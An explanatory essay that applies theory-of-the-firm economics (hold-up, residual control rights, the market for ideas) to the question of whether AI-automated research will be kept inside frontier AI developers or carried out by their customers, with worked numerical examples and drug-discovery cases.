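# Will automated research and development be pulled inside frontier AI companies or spread across many users?

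## Automated research and the ways it can be organised

In automated research and development (R&D), AI systems do much of the work of choosing, running and interpreting investigations. Scientists have long used software to fit curves and search databases. Language models with access to a computer can now propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, interpret the result and decide what to try next.

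Only a handful of companies train the models that do this best. They are called frontier developers because their models are at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. Each can sell other people the tools to do research, or do the research itself and make money from the discoveries. In practice they do both, and the balance affects who earns the money from a new medicine and how many people get to decide what powerful systems work on.

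### What a frontier developer sells

A frontier developer usually sells the use of a model without giving customers its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Consumers subscribe to a chat application. Businesses usually connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface, or API, and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic (2026) makes the same division in its usage studies, treating Claude.ai as consumer use and the API as mostly business use. In both cases, the model runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company, and the supplier sets the terms, including the price and the forbidden uses.

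Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use them. Several earlier papers counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company had access to it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that definition because a model on general sale may also be writing the training code for its successor. They count a model as internally deployed if its work shapes the company's AI research, development or core infrastructure. Their definition is better for the question of where research happens, but it leaves out a developer's projects in other fields, such as chemistry, which are also relevant to that question.

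Exclusive access to a model is often temporary, and a model used only inside a company can become a product the next month. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that researchers at frontier AI companies frequently start working with a new model before its release.

### AI R&D and downstream R&D

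Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Collecting training data falls under it, and so do new algorithms, better chips and new tools for models to use. They set aside materials science and drug discovery. Those are downstream R&D: research in other fields that uses AI as an input. (They also call AI R&D "automated" as soon as any use of AI speeds it up, which is a much looser standard than the one at the head of this section. By that standard a programmer with a good autocomplete is already doing automated research.)

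AI R&D is worth separating from downstream R&D because its results can feed back into the research itself. A better training method yields a better model, which can then help find the next training method, whereas a better battery material just yields better batteries. Some systems do both kinds of R&D. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite and test an algorithm. It found a more efficient way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and sped up the training of its own underlying language model, and it also produced new algorithms in mathematics and computer science.

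### One project from question to sale

If a small biotechnology firm wants a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, somebody has to choose the research question: which protein in the diseased tissue the drug should act on, and in which patients. A model can read the literature and suggest targets, but much of the relevant data, such as patient records or the results of abandoned trials, is unpublished.

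The next stage is generating ideas, in this case designs for molecules that might bind to the protein. This stage relies on the model and on computing power, of which it can use a great deal. The economist Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, contrasts it with ordinary chatbot use. Asking a chatbot one question recovers most of what an expert would think about a problem, and asking again adds little. But when searching for something new, it may be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem if the solution applies widely enough.

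The firm next has to make the molecules and test them on cells and animals, which requires a laboratory, people or robots to run it, and time. Cunningham examines the common claim that experiments will be the bottleneck, since an automated biologist still needs a lab and an automated AI researcher still needs a lot of chips. He thinks this depends on whether the problem has a simple hidden structure. If it does, more thinking can substitute for more data; otherwise, someone has to take measurements. It is rarely obvious beforehand whether a given disease has such a structure, although Cunningham notes that many domains turned out to be simpler than they looked.

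A firm with a molecule that works in mice still has to find a way to manufacture it, establish a safe dose and run trials in patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, has to approve the drug before the firm may sell it. Selling it takes patents, distribution and insurers willing to pay. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for everything an innovator needs, besides the idea itself, to profit from it.

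An AI R&D project goes through the same stages but needs fewer purchased inputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes one that the company published in April 2026. People at the company chose the question, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rule. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another over 800 cumulative hours. The computing power cost roughly $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour.

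That project needed no laboratory beyond a supply of computing power, and the researchers needed no regulator's approval to use what they found. The project fell short in development, because the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. If it had, the method would have gone into the next model, and customers would have paid for it indirectly by paying for access to that model.

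### From closed doors to published weights

A developer with a model that can do research can use it in a range of ways, which differ in how much of the work outsiders can do.

| Arrangement | Who can put the model to work | How the developer gains from the research |
|---|---|---|
| Purely internal use | Its own staff | Better or cheaper models |
| Its own downstream projects | Its own staff, working in another field | Sale or licensing of the discovery |
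| Joint projects | Its staff together with a partner's | A fee, or a share of the result |
| Tiered access | Selected users get the stronger models or features, everyone else the weaker ones | Fees that differ by tier |
| General API access | Any customer who accepts the terms | A fee for each token |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing directly; perhaps paid hosting or reputation |

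The top two rows are cases of vertical integration, in which one firm performs successive stages of production. Here the firm both supplies the model and does the research that uses it. Google's use of AlphaEvolve on its own data centres belongs in the first row, and OpenAI's published results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science belong in the second. OpenAI explains in *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) that it also works with outside partners in government agencies, national laboratories, universities and medicine, including the US Department of Energy.

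A fee per token does not depend on what a discovery turns out to be worth, so joint projects raise the question of how the developer should be paid. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, whom Cunningham quotes, said in January 2026 that as AI moves into scientific research and drug discovery, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." (IP is intellectual property, chiefly patents and copyright.) A developer could also write a royalty into an ordinary API contract. The customer's researchers would then use the model as they would under general access, but the developer would share in the proceeds as it would in a joint project.

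Developers can tier access by profession and price, as OpenAI is doing by giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. They can also withhold a model entirely, or withhold its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The scaffold can matter as much as a new version of the model. On one task, making a piece of low-level code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190 times in Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times in an experimental one. Two laboratories using the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities if their scaffolds differ.

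An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and alter it themselves. Users have to provide their own computing power, but the developer cannot raise the price, read their queries or withdraw the model once copies are in circulation. A licence may still forbid certain uses, though the developer cannot enforce it by cutting off access.

Few developers will use only one of the arrangements in the table. A company could publish the weights of a small model, sell a larger one through its API, lend a stronger one to a hospital group, and keep the newest for its own researchers, all at the same time.

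### Performing, directing and owning

The question of whether research is happening inside an AI company can be about who or what carries out the steps, who directs the work, or who owns the results. Directing the work means picking the problem, judging the results and deciding when to stop. Ownership covers the patents, the data and the income.

Most measurements concern performance. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier developer into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says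 Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that by Anthropic's own count on this scale, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026 and worked fully autonomously on none of it. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Outsiders can check such figures only in part. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluation group, had found most informative.

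People have kept more control over the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This division between directing and performing research fits poorly with the division between scientists and engineers, the two main jobs at such companies. Toner and colleagues list designing experiments among the scientists' tasks, but in Anthropic's supervision project the agents designed every experiment. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, which took a small part of the labour but determined the purpose of the other 800 hours.

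A supplier can partly direct its customers' research without choosing their topics, for example by forbidding work on dangerous pathogens in its terms of use.

Ownership depends on law and contract, and need not go to whoever does the work. The firm with the lung drug, for example, might rent a frontier model through an API. Its chemists would choose the protein and decide what counts as a good candidate. The model, running in the developer's data centre, would design the molecules and pick which ones the firm's laboratory should make next. If one of them became a drug, the contract might give the firm the patent and the developer 3% of sales, which would be $30 million a year on annual sales of $1 billion.

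In this case the developer's model did most of the design work, on the developer's machines, and the firm's laboratory did the rest. The firm directed the project throughout and owns the result, although the developer has a claim on part of the income. The project would be classed as largely inside the AI company based on where the computing took place, but outside it based on patent ownership.

Small changes to the contract alter one answer without affecting the others. If the developer takes the patent and licenses the firm to sell the drug, the experiments stay the same, but the developer now decides who else may make the drug. If the developer picks the protein and pays the firm to test molecules, the firm's laboratory does the same work as before, but to answer a question the developer chose.

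## What theories of the firm say about who should own research

A biotechnology firm can rent an AI developer's model, or the developer can buy the firm. The chemists and the model might run the same experiments either way, so it is not obvious why ownership should matter. Economists have studied the general question since the 1930s, under the name "theory of the firm". They wrote mostly about factories, coal mines and, later, drug laboratories, but the mechanisms they described also apply to a developer and the researchers who use its model.

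### The cost of using a market

In the textbook account of an economy, prices direct resources, so workers move to another industry if they can earn more there. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this account fails inside a company, where a worker changes department because a manager orders it. He argued that people replace prices with orders because using markets has costs. Buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. In a long-term contract, they cannot foresee exactly what they will want, so they agree on broad limits and later instruct the supplier within them, much as a manager instructs an employee.

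Running a firm has its own costs. As managers take on more transactions, each new one becomes harder to organise, and they make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the market.

Market costs are low for a laboratory that wants ordinary use of a model. The developer publishes a price per token and standard terms, and the laboratory can start the same day. Its position is roughly that of the Lancashire cotton weavers Coase mentions, who owned very little but directed their own work, because they could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. Costs rise when the laboratory wants something not on the price list, such as a model adapted to its own test results and paid for with a royalty instead of a fee. Lawyers then have to settle who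 may see the data, who gets the patent and what counts as a success. A developer with its own chemistry division would avoid that negotiation, but it would have to manage chemists and may do so badly.

Government policy can also affect whether firms do work themselves or buy it from others. A sales tax falls on a trade between two firms but not on the same transfer inside one firm, so it tends to make firms larger. A safety rule that covered models only once developers sold access to them, and not during internal use, would likewise encourage internal research.

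### Specific investments and hold-up

From the 1970s, Oliver Williamson concentrated on one problem with markets, which economists call hold-up. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) summarises his argument, some investments are worth much less outside the relationship they were made for. Once the investment is made, the trading partner can demand better terms, and the investor has little choice but to accept if the contract does not cover the matter. An investor who foresees this may go ahead only if both sides belong to one firm.

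In his published Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates hold-up with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term coal contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more. A plant owner who expects this may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs.

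A drug firm can get into the same position with a model. Suppose it spends a year formatting its records for one developer's system and writing the control software for its laboratory robots around that developer's tools. The developer then raises the price, retires the version the firm has tested, or narrows the range of biological questions the model will answer. Switching would mean redoing much of the year's work. The firm could keep its software compatible with several models, which is the equivalent of building between several mines, but it would lose some performance.

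The firm can also hold up the developer. A developer that adapts a model to one firm's unusual experiments gets little from that work if the firm cancels, so the firm can demand better terms by threatening to cancel.

### Residual control rights

Williamson clearly explained what firms gain by merging, but he attributed the drawbacks to bureaucracy. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) found a mechanism that explains both. No contract covers every use of an asset, so somebody has to decide how to use it in the cases the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the right to make those decisions, which economists call residual control rights.

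If the power plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses. The owner can then safely build the plant next to the mine. But the mine's former owner, now an employee, needs permission to try an idea for running the mine better, and the new owner can demand a share of the gain, so she has less reason to come up with ideas. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on whose investment matters more, the plant owner's or hers.

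Under an API contract, the developer keeps the residual control rights over the model. It decides which version runs, when to withdraw it and, unless the contract specifies it, how much computation goes into each answer. Hart describes a similar gap in American governments' contracts with private prison companies. These cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but are much vaguer about the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified ones. A developer that served a cheaper version of its model at busy times might likewise stay within its contract. Users of an open-weight model hold most of these rights over their own copies.

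Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the theory to many people and many assets. They concluded that assets useful only in combination should have one owner, and that people indispensable to an asset should own it. AI R&D on a closed model fits the first result well. The parameters, training code and computing cluster are worth far more together than apart, and an outsider who finds a way to improve a particular closed model can do little with the idea alone. Downstream R&D fits it less well, because a drug firm's laboratory and data are useful with any good model.

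Hart notes that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand an enormous raise before switching to cleaner coal. Buying a biotechnology firm has always carried this risk, since its best chemists can leave. A model cannot leave, and whoever owns its parameters has residual control over it, which no employer has ever had over a chemist. The more of the research models do, the less an acquirer depends on the chemists staying.

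### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a drug firm and a developer have a joint project worth 100. Each can also make an investment that no contract can specify properly. The drug firm can prepare its data carefully, which costs 35 and adds 60 to the project's value. The developer can specialise its model, which costs 25 and adds 40. If both invest, the surplus is 100 + 60 − 35 + 40 − 25 = 140.

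They bargain afterwards over how to divide the gains. Each receives what its investment would earn without the other party, plus half of the rest. If an investment adds *v* to the project and would earn *o* without the partner, the investor receives *o* + (*v* − *o*)/2, which equals (*v* + *o*)/2. The investor will invest only if that exceeds the cost. How they split the original 100 does not affect this decision.

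If the two firms had separate owners, the drug firm could take its prepared data to another developer and earn 20, while the developer would earn nothing from its specialised model without this drug firm's laboratory. If the developer owned everything, including the laboratory and the data, it could hire other scientists and earn 30 from the model. The drug firm's people would earn nothing from their data work if they left, because the developer would keep the data.

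| | Return on data work (cost 35) | Return on specialising (cost 25) | Who invests | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 20 + 40/2 = 40 | 0 + 40/2 = 20 | Drug firm only | 100 + 60 − 35 = 125 |
| Developer owns everything | 0 + 60/2 = 30 | 30 + 10/2 = 35 | Developer only | 100 + 40 − 25 = 115 |

Separate ownership is better by 10, although neither arrangement reaches 140. Letting the drug firm own everything, including the model, would not help, because the firm already prepares the data and the developer would still recover only 20 of the 25 it spent on specialising.

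Now suppose that specialisation is a bigger undertaking that costs 50, adds 80, and would earn 60 for a developer that owned the laboratory. With separate owners, the developer would receive 80/2 = 40, which is less than 50, so it does not specialise and the surplus stays at 125. If the developer owns everything, it receives 60 plus half of the remaining 20, or 70, so it specialises and the surplus rises to 100 + 80 − 50 = 130. Developer ownership is now better because the developer's unspecifiable work has become more important, although the drug firm's data work is just as valuable as before.

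Either of two changes to the original example would make ownership matter much less. First, if the parties could write the specialisation into a contract, the drug firm could pay for it. The developer would lose 5 by specialising and the drug firm would gain 20, so any payment between 5 and 20 would leave both better off. Second, if the developer could earn more than 10 by selling the specialised model to other laboratories, it would specialise without a merger, and separate owners would reach the full 140.

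Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) designed a cleverer contract that might work even when courts cannot observe the investments. Hart explains it with the coal mine. The manager announces her cost, and the power plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine and is then offered a price for her coal halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she accepts, she must have exaggerated, since she would lose money on the sale at her announced cost, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. In theory she tells the truth from the start, and it doesn't matter who owns what. Hart knew of no real contract that worked this way, and concluded that people are not as rational as his own theory had assumed. This is awkward for the theory, since it implies that ownership matters only because people fail to use contracts that would make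 it irrelevant.

### When the researcher has no money

Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, applied the same reasoning to research. A research unit supplies effort that no contract can specify, and a customer supplies money and other inputs. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance, so the contract can settle only who will own it. If the research unit owns it, the unit negotiates a licence fee once it has found something, whereas a customer who owns it takes the result without paying the unit anything extra. Ownership should go to the side whose contribution makes more difference.

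A poor laboratory may not get ownership of its research, even when its owning the research would create more total value. Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to the customer and has a 30% chance of success if the laboratory does only what it must. Extra effort costs the laboratory 9 and raises the chance to 50%. If the laboratory owns the result and bargains for half its value, it makes the effort, because it then expects 25 − 9 = 16, against 15 without it. The customer expects 25, for a total of 41. If the customer owns the result, the laboratory does the minimum and the customer expects 30. The customer would therefore want at least 5 to give up ownership, which a poor laboratory may be unable to pay.

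Laboratory ownership creates more value, but the customer is better off refusing it. The laboratory could buy the customer's agreement with an upfront payment of between 5 and 16, if it had the cash. It cannot promise the customer a larger share of the proceeds instead, because that would weaken its own incentive to work. If 60% went to the customer, the laboratory would expect 20 − 9 = 11 with the extra effort and 12 without, so it would not make the effort. When customer ownership would create more value, a rich customer can pay the laboratory for it. Consistent with this, Lerner and Merges (1998) found in *The Control of Technology Alliances* that research firms in biotechnology alliances kept more control rights when they had more money.

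A university group or small biotechnology firm that works with a frontier developer will probably have too little money to buy the rights to its discoveries. A developer with a strong bargaining position may therefore end up owning them, even when the scientists would make more discoveries if they were the owners. A large drug company could afford to buy the rights.

Automation also changes whose effort needs a reward. A royalty for the developer does not make a model work harder, but it does affect the people at the developer who decide how much computing power and which engineers a project gets. A contract can specify an amount of computing power, but not the attention of good engineers. If automated research comes to need more computing power and less of that attention, the developer's contribution will become easier to buy for a fee, and the case for giving the developer ownership will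 weaken. Choosing a promising disease target, or noticing that an odd result matters, is much harder to write into a contract than computing power. As long as people outside the developer do that better, the theory favours leaving ownership with them.

### Know-how that a central owner can hold

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. His argument also applies to research laboratories. A chemist who knows which reactions fail in humid weather can use that knowledge better than a distant head office.

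In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) used the property-rights framework to study how advanced AI affects Hayek's argument. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two branches. In research, the headquarters could be a developer and the managers could run laboratories. The outcome depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the value of a manager's investment increases when headquarters directs both assets together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the investment's value the manager could realise without headquarters.

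The parties split the gains according to the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the group could form. The rule gives a weight of one sixth to what a manager and headquarters can produce as a pair, and one half to what the manager can produce alone. Central ownership multiplies the pair's part by λ but removes the manager's ability to produce alone. It therefore strengthens the managers' incentives if

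λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has stronger incentives when it is the owner, so central ownership does better whenever this condition holds, and may do better even when it does not. If a laboratory could realise 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the return on the laboratory's work by more than 60% to meet the condition. If it could realise 50% alone, the increase would have to be more than 150%.

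This calculation is irrelevant when knowledge is scattered in the way Hayek described. If only the manager has the know-how that makes a laboratory productive, and cannot pass it on, headquarters gains no bargaining power from owning the building. Central ownership then only reduces the manager's reward, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this result because it can turn know-how into something a central owner can store and copy. AI systems already learn the habits of expert workers from transcripts of their conversations. A laboratory produces similar material in notebooks, instrument logs and records of abandoned experiments. Once the central owner can hold the know-how as well as the building, the condition on λ applies again.

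Headquarters must also be able to handle all that information. If it oversees *N* assets but can process only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten laboratories and α at 0.2, a headquarters needs a λ above about 2.5 if it can follow five of them, but only about 1.24 if AI allows it to follow all ten.

All this removes an obstacle to central ownership but does not show that central ownership is better. If λ is close to 1, central ownership brings no gain. Much of the evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer for centralisation comes from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But shops in a chain do nearly the same thing every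 day, whereas running two nearly identical research projects would waste money. The chapter allows that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation or uncertainty, and that machine learning struggles with rare cases for which little data exists. Both conditions are common in research. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy. They may be right, but research seems likely to be among the last areas where such cases become less common.

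In these theories, knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters. If headquarters' know-how becomes easy to transfer, local owners can use it without giving up their independence. Selling access to a model that has learned much of the published chemistry transfers know-how on a large scale.

Know-how also does not reach a central owner automatically. An independent laboratory that lets a developer record everything its chemists do is making an investment that could weaken its position in the next negotiation. If the laboratory expects this, it may withhold its notebooks.

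### Cheaper contracts

AI could also favour markets by making them easier to use, in line with Coase's original argument. Software agents can search for suppliers, compare their offers, draft agreements and check deliveries. A small firm with few administrative staff could then buy the synthesis of a molecule from one specialist and the animal tests from another. If agents can also foresee more of what might go wrong, contracts will leave fewer decisions to whoever holds residual control, and ownership will matter less. Agents might also be able to carry out the elaborate announcements and challenges that Maskin and Tirole designed, which people do not seem to use.

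However, AI also makes firms cheaper to run. The same agents can summarise a hundred internal projects for one manager and catch mistakes in how she allocates staff. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms, since managers could direct people far away, but he added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it cut the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising work inside the firm. Likewise, knowing that AI reduces contracting costs is not enough to predict its effect on the size of firms.

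The balance probably differs between stages of research. A standard toxicity test is easy to describe and to check, so agents could soon make it very cheap to buy. When a team is still working out which question to ask, faster drafting helps little because nobody yet knows what to put in the contract. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that even contracts between machines will stay incomplete, partly because machines create new contingencies.

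Low contracting costs also don't prevent hold-up, in which one side makes an investment that is useless elsewhere and the other then demands better terms. AI may reduce this risk by making more investments transferable. Coding agents are good at converting data and rewriting software to work with a different supplier's model, and a supplier would find it hard to exploit a drug firm that could switch within a week.

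### Conditions that outsiders can observe

Most of the quantities in these theories have rough counterparts that somebody could measure.

| Condition | Favours separate owners | Favours developer ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving a project to another model | Low | High |
| Other buyers for a specialised model | Many | Few, unless the developer also owns a laboratory |
| The laboratory's know-how | In the heads of people who are hard to replace | In records that a developer can store and process |
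| Work that contracts cannot specify | Mostly the laboratory's | Mostly the developer's |
| Gain from running many projects together | Small | Large |
| The laboratory's finances | It can afford to buy ownership | It cannot, even where it should own the result |

The first condition is probably the easiest to watch, and a small change in it can reverse the answer. In the original example, the prepared data would earn 20 with another developer. Suppose the other developers fall behind and that figure drops to 5. The drug firm would then receive (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5 for work that costs 35, so it stops preparing data. With separate owners nobody invests and the surplus falls to 100, while developer ownership still yields 115. The developer becomes the more efficient owner because the drug firm's alternatives are worse, even though the developer is no better at drug research. A good open-weight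 model would improve those alternatives again.

The condition about running many projects together is the hardest to judge from outside. A developer with fifty drug programmes might learn from failures in one how to avoid failures in another, or the programmes might have little in common. Comparing success rates as a company adds programmes would help to settle this, but drug development is so slow that the comparison would take years.

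### What the theories leave out

Practitioners do not always worry about the problem that dominates this literature. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, drew on detailed discussions with people who work on such alliances. These people emphasised spillovers, meaning effects on the partners' other business, and contracting difficulties that arise after the deal, more than specific investments and hold-up. Spillovers are a serious matter when a laboratory's questions pass through a developer's computers, since a list of questions can reveal which diseases and molecules look promising. (A seller of ideas faces a related difficulty, Arrow's information paradox: a buyer cannot value an idea without seeing it, and need not pay after seeing it.)

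The property-rights models also assume that bargaining after the investments goes smoothly, so the only loss comes from underinvestment. Hart regards this as a significant limitation, since firms may exist partly to reduce wasteful disputes. A merger that looks pointless in the worked example might still make sense if the alternative were two years of litigation over a patent.

Another assumption is that the two parties pick whichever arrangement gives them the largest combined total. A developer could have other reasons to buy a laboratory, such as keeping a valuable dataset from a rival. Coase quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought the chance of monopoly profit gave firms a powerful incentive to expand without limit, but Coase left monopoly out of his own explanation. He also considered whether some people might pay for the pleasure of directing others, but thought this unimportant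 because managers are usually paid to direct.

The totals in the example, 125 and 130, cover only the two parties. They leave out the effects on patients, competing laboratories and anyone a dangerous discovery might harm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can turn into political power, for instance through lobbying, but their condition on λ does not include that risk.

The models also assume that anyone willing to pay can get the inputs for a project. But a developer's computing power is limited, and using it to study a drug firm's molecules leaves less for training the next AI model. A company that owns a discovery also may not earn an income from it without the complementary assets that the economist David Teece made central to his account of who profits from innovation.

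## When keeping discoveries pays more than selling access

A developer whose model can design drugs could rent it to every drug company, or keep it and design its own drugs. Renting it out brings in fees from thousands of customers' projects at once. A discovery can earn far more than the fee for finding it, but usually only while few others have it, so the choice depends heavily on how soon someone else could make the same discovery.

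### Sharing knowledge and creating it

Developers used to train language models mostly on human judgement, such as ratings by paid workers. Those models could answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely beyond it. They were useful because they gave people access to knowledge that others already had, such as when a lawyer asked a medical question. In his February 2026 essay, Cunningham calls them knowledge-sharing models and thinks the natural way to profit from one is to sell access broadly.

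Since about 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to achieve results that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Human opinion no longer limits how good these models can get, and Cunningham calls them knowledge-creating models. One of his examples is TTT-Discover, which set records in mathematics, algorithm design and biology. Its low-level code for AI chips ran up to twice as fast as earlier efforts.

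He presents this as a continuum, and one model can do both jobs. But buyers of new knowledge have more to lose when others get it too. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to treat a sprained ankle loses nothing when others learn it, whereas a manufacturer that learns to make steel with a fifth less labour loses most of its advantage once its competitors can do the same.

### What a better recipe is worth

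Cunningham sketches a simple economy to show why. It has *L* people, each with one unit of labour, and they make a single good. People know different recipes for it, and a recipe's cost is the labour it takes to make one unit. Call the lowest cost c₁ and the second-lowest c₂. Whoever has the best recipe hires everyone else. Each worker makes 1/c₁ units, but the employer only has to match what the holder of the second-best recipe could pay, which is 1/c₂. Therefore

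output = L/c₁

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)(L − 1)

The last term is *L* − 1 because the recipe's holder does not have to hire itself.

In an economy of 101 people, suppose one unit of output takes 0.8 of a person's labor with the best recipe and 1 with the second-best. Output with the best recipe is 101/0.8 = 126.25. If only one firm has that recipe, each of its 100 hired workers makes 1.25 units and earns 1, so the firm's profit is 0.25 × 100 = 25. If a second firm obtains the recipe, the two firms bid for workers until the wage reaches 1.25 and the profit vanishes. Output is still 126.25, but the workers now get the whole gain. A developer could therefore get almost nothing by selling the recipe to two competing firms, whereas a single firm would pay up to 25 for exclusive rights.

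Selling widely destroys value only when buyers compete with one another. If the recipe instead only helped people with their own work, as medical advice does, the developer could sell it to each of the other 100 people for up to 0.25 and collect the same 25.

The sole owner of a discovery also need not be the developer who made it. Suppose one firm already has the 0.8 recipe, everyone else has the recipe that costs 1, and a developer finds one that costs 0.75. If the developer goes into business itself, it has to outbid the existing firm for workers, and its profit is (1/0.75 − 1/0.8) × 100, or about 8.3. If the existing firm gets exclusive use of the new recipe, its profit is (1/0.75 − 1) × 100, or about 33.3. That firm would earn nothing if the developer entered the market, so it would pay up to 33.3 to prevent that. The developer therefore earns the most by selling to a single buyer. Cunningham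 therefore expects developers either to use new knowledge themselves or to license it to partners.

The sketch assumes that two firms with the same recipe compete away all their profit, but real firms with the same process often keep some. A larger gap is that an API customer buys a way to search for recipes, and two customers reduce each other's profits only if they search for the same one. Cunningham suspects they often would. He speculates that a billion practical problems may reduce to a dozen or so deep ones, in which case a developer would spend heavily on the deep problems and then solve everyone's particular versions cheaply. He also predicts a "land-grab", with firms rushing to patent whatever models can now discover. The patents might reward discoveries that somebody would soon have made anyway.

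### Selling the discovery itself

To sell a recipe to the existing firm, the developer has to show that it works, which leads to the information paradox described in Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). For example, a developer might tell a drug company that it knows which protein drives pulmonary fibrosis. The company can start work without paying if the developer names the protein, but otherwise it can't tell whether the finding is real. Arrow thought that such a buyer might offer the average value of similar information in the past. That price is too low for an exceptional discovery, so its owner has a reason to use the discovery rather than sell it.

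After a sale, any buyer can copy the information at little or no cost and pass it on. Without legal protection, the original owner can therefore keep an effective monopoly only by using the information instead of selling it. Arrow considered this a poor solution because it keeps the information from people who could use it at no extra cost, and because the owner may exploit it less well than others would.

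*Is there a market for ideas?* (Gans and Stern, 2008) identifies two properties that can make an idea hard to sell. The first, value rivalry, is how much an idea loses value when others have it. It is high for a financial algorithm and low for music or medical knowledge. When it is high, a seller cannot show the idea to several bidders without reducing its value to the winner. The second, user reproducibility, is how cheaply a buyer can copy the idea for others. When copying is cheap, the first buyer can become a competing seller and push the price towards zero, so every buyer would rather wait for someone else to buy first.

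A rule for trading shares is easy to copy and quickly loses value when others use it, so whoever finds it has a strong reason to keep it secret. A mathematical proof is just as easy to copy, but hardly anyone would pay for exclusive use of it, and a developer gains more from the reputation that publishing it brings. A manufacturing process can be safer to license if it depends heavily on the skill of the people who run it.

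Patents help with both problems. A developer with a patent on a molecule can show it to ten drug companies at once, and the licence can forbid the buyer to pass it on. A patent can also extend a short lead. A developer six months ahead of its rivals only has to stay ahead until it files, and the protection can last twenty years from filing. But a patent doesn't cover everything that others can learn from a discovery. Arrow gives the example of a metal found to resist high heat. Even if every user of the metal pays, another inventor can take the hint and test chemically related metals without paying. Similarly, a drug company that learns from a competitor's patent which protein matters can design a different molecule to act on it.

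Licensing records suggest that patents matter a good deal. *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market For Ideas* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2007) studied 198 technologies that start-ups licensed to other firms in the 1990s, comparing the date of each licence with the date on which the US patent office told the start-up which claims it would allow. Once that notice arrived, the rate at which start-ups signed licences rose by 70–80%. The effect was weaker where there were substitutes for patents, such as copyright or the brokers and reputations of Silicon Valley. Every technology in the sample eventually found a licensee, so the result is about when ideas sell and cannot show how many go unsold. But timing matters to a developer that generates drug candidates quickly, and biotechnology firms in the sample waited 38 months on average for their notice.

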